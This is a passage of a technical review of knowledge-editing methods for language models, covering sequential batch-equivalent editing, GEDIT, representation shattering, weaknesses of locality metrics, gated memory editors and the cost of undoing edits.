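In November 2026, Liu and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* how to get the batch result from edits that arrive one at a time. Leaving out the constants that weight the two goals, the best joint change for t edits is

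ΔW = BA⁻¹, where A = C + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σᵢ rᵢkᵢᵀ

Here kᵢ is the key for edit i, rᵢ is the vector that edit i must add to the original layer's output, and C summarises the keys to preserve. When a new edit arrives, the method adds that edit's terms to the sums A and B and solves for all the edits again.

Existing methods take shortcuts, which affect how far the weights can drift:

- Methods that ignore earlier edits leave their keys out of A. Each edit can then add up to the same fixed amount to the size of the weights, so the worst case grows in proportion to t.
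- Methods that remember earlier keys use the A that exists when each edit arrives. Since A grows with every edit, edit number i can add at most about 1/i as much as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like the logarithm of t.
- The batch-equivalent method applies the latest A to every edit. Each of the t edits can contribute at most about 1/t, so the total stays bounded.

After 10,000 edits, the limits are therefore about 10,000, 10 and 1 times the limit for a single edit. These limits assume that the keys and the vectors r stay bounded in size. This assumption can fail as a model approaches collapse, because damaged weights produce larger activations. In a version of MEMIT that stored earlier keys, weight size rose sharply at around 6,000 edits and performance dropped sharply.

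The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT survived all 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3 8B. The table gives percentages.

| Edits | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The model's general ability held up well, but it still answered half of the reworded prompts incorrectly. Its locality scores are low partly because the scoring is strict; even unedited GPT-J gets only 14.3% on CounterFact under similar rules. The decline in the locality score is therefore more informative than its level, and it fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

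The match with batch editing is exact only when each layer has its own fixed targets. MEMIT's changes to early layers alter the inputs to later layers, so the result can differ from that of a true batch edit.

### Protecting the directions that matter most

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GEDIT, another method from November 2026. GEDIT finds the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys (85%, for example) and forbids any weight change that acts on them, so the edit can use only the rest of the key.

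GEDIT also adjusts how strongly it protects existing knowledge for each edit. For a single edit, the layer's output changes by

E / (1 + E) × r

where E is the edit's "editability". A high E means that the key lies mostly in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, or that the protection is weak. With E = 2, the edit writes two-thirds of the intended change. Under a fixed penalty, edits with low E often failed, while those with high E usually succeeded but did more damage. GEDIT sets the penalty separately for each edit to keep E at a chosen value.

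The researchers also added each part of GEDIT to existing editors and made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, protecting the main directions raised AlphaEdit's success from zero to 77.8%, but only delayed the collapse of two other editors, EMMET and HSE. Adjusting the penalty prevented the collapse of EMMET and HSE, but only delayed AlphaEdit's from 2,000 edits to 5,000. An editor may therefore need both parts.

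An edit could survive and still damage unrelated facts. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit with the protected directions reached 85.4% edit success, but its locality was 4.2%, compared with 14.3% before editing.

GEDIT sometimes disturbed the layer's outputs for ordinary text more than HSE did, but it had better locality. The total size of a weight change therefore doesn't fully predict the harm it does.

A third November paper, *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty that pushes the less important entries of r towards zero, so that two edits are less likely to write to the same dimensions. In Qwen2.5 7B, this halved the average overlap between edits' vectors. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 70.0% of unrelated prompts, compared with 41.9% for ordinary MEMIT. Edit success also rose, from 92.3%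 to 99.9%. The main tests used batches, so they don't show whether the penalty would prevent collapse over thousands of separate updates.

### Representation shattering

Overlapping keys explain how an edit reaches other facts, but an edit can also distort the way a model organises related concepts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a two-layer model trained on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three different circular orders. The facts gave each entity's neighbours up to four places away in either direction. The model learned to represent the entities as a ring and could infer relations that its training data didn't state.

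Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D(after) − D(before)‖ / ‖D(before)‖

D is the matrix of distances, and ‖D‖ is its overall size. R is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if every distance doubles. The table shows average results for facts the editor was supposed to preserve, grouped by how far the false neighbour was from the true one.

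| Distance from true neighbour | Distortion (R) | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 75.4 |

Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss. The correlation doesn't prove that distortion caused the loss, because another factor, such as an unusually large weight change, could have caused both.

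The effect was milder in a real model, Llama 3 8B, which represents the months of the year as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the truth, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. This suggests that, for ordinary facts, a small correction may do less harm than an edit that contradicts much of what the model learned in training.

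### What locality scores miss

Standard locality tests can miss much of this damage. They sample only a few prompts per edit, and many compare the model's answers with the dataset's rather than with its answers before the edit. If a model answers 40 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and an edit breaks 15 of those answers but fixes 18 others, its locality score rises from 40% to 43%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found that this happens in practice in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). They made 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch, then scored the model on unrelated questions in two ways. The usual score is the share of the dataset's answer tokens that the model predicts under teacher forcing. The other is how often the model's most likely next token is the same as before the edits.

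| Method | Usual locality score | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 48.0 | 13.8 |

AdaEdit, another weight-editing method, preserved knowledge best by the usual score and even scored higher than the unedited model. But it changed the most likely token on 86% of the questions.

ZsRE is especially poor for this purpose because the model agreed with the dataset on only about a third of the locality questions. On the rest, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right, because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, and the start of a name often makes the rest predictable.

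CounterFact's usual locality score compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects, and it barely responds to damage. When Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of MEMIT's protection by a factor of 10,000, that score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of prompts that kept the same most likely token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 77.4%, for MEMIT at its usual setting.

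Comparing the next token can also exaggerate the harm. ZsRE edits train the model to answer with a bare name, so it may no longer begin its answers with "The". That is an unintended change in style, but the fact may be intact.

Papers also define "locality" differently. *MetaKE* (2026) defines it as agreement with the model's own answers before editing, so an unedited model always scores 100%. Others define it as agreement with the dataset, and an unedited model may then score 14% or 24%. A locality score therefore means little without the definition used and the unedited model's score.

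### How gated edits fail

A gate can stay closed on prompts that should open it. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GRACE had perfect locality on ZsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits. But on ZsRE it gave the new answer to only 28.5% of the edited questions, the same share as the unedited model, so its gate evidently almost never opened. GRACE did far better on edited prompts in other papers, so this result probably depends on its settings or on how the test presented the questions.

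A wider gate can open on the wrong prompts, as the tests of GRACE's radius showed. A trained gate can also do this when prompts differ from its training data. RECIPE retrieves a stored edit and converts it into vectors placed before the question. Its locality was 97.5% on ZsRE but 61.1% on CounterFact and 56.8% on RippleEdits. Jung and colleagues' own system, LightEdit, stores each fact as text outside the model and uses a separate classifier to decide whether the fact is relevant. Its locality was 97.8% or higher on all three datasets, but it has to run a retrieval system and another model before answering.

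More entries mean more chances for a false match. Suppose each entry has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching an unrelated prompt, independently of the others. About 1% of unrelated prompts would then trigger at least one entry in a memory of 1,000, rising to 63% with 100,000 entries. Several entries can also match the same prompt. GRACE shrinks their radii to reduce this overlap, and a system with several memories may use the wrong one. Chen, Deng and colleagues add that such memories scale badly if nobody removes outdated entries.

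SCAN's benchmark scores stayed steady and EngramEdit introduced few new errors, so a gate can protect general ability well. Most of the risk is on prompts that resemble an edit, and general benchmarks rarely include such prompts.

### Memory, time and undoing an edit

Weight edits don't make the finished model larger or slower, but editing takes time and memory. GEDIT took about 12 hours on one GPU to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J or Llama 3 8B, or roughly four seconds per edit. The matrix A in the batch-equivalent method has about 206 million entries per edited layer in Llama 3 8B, but it doesn't grow with the number of edits.

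Stored edits take up more space as they accumulate. At two bytes per number, 1,000 separate GRACE entries of the size described earlier would need about 30 megabytes. The same number of SCAN edits would need up to 3.6 gigabytes, and uncompressed SAKE matrices would need about 34 gigabytes. *LadderEdit* (2026) allocates limited storage by keeping a rough version of as many edits as possible before storing any of them more precisely. SCAN needs the most computation to run, because it builds a graph for every prompt.

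Anyone with a copy of the original weights can undo all weight edits at once, but undoing a single edit is harder. An editor who saved that edit's ΔW can subtract it, though any adjustments that later edits made to compensate for its effects would remain. In principle, the editor can avoid this problem with the batch-equivalent formula by removing the edit's terms from A and B and solving again. If the targets stay fixed, the result is the model that the remaining edits alone would have produced.

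The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What changes | Typical side effect | Test that reveals it | Can one edit be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edits (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | MLP weights | Leaks into similar subjects; collapse after many edits | Comparison with the unedited model's answers; repeated benchmarks | Only roughly, unless the editor can solve again without it |
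| Adjusting existing features | Activations during a run | Other facts that use the feature change | RAVEL's Isolation score | Yes, by stopping the intervention |
| Added directions (REMEDI, SAKE, MEGA) | Activations, usually behind a gate | Other facts about the subject change | RippleEdits questions about other relations | Yes, by deleting the vector or map |
| Lookup entries (GRACE) | A table attached to one layer | Missed rewordings; conflicts between entries | Rewordings and prompts close to the key | Mostly, but neighbouring radii stay altered |
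| Shared memory (WISE, MEMOIR, MicroEdit) | An extra matrix or an SAE decoder | New edits weaken old ones | Retesting early edits after later ones | No, although removing the whole memory undoes them all |
| Saved transcoder features (SCAN) | Decoder vectors used when the gate opens | The gate opens for similar subjects | CounterFact's locality prompts | Yes, by deleting the entry |
| Phrase table (EngramEdit) | Entries added to a trained memory | Changes wherever the phrase appears | Unrelated prompts containing the phrase | Usually, unless facts share an entry |
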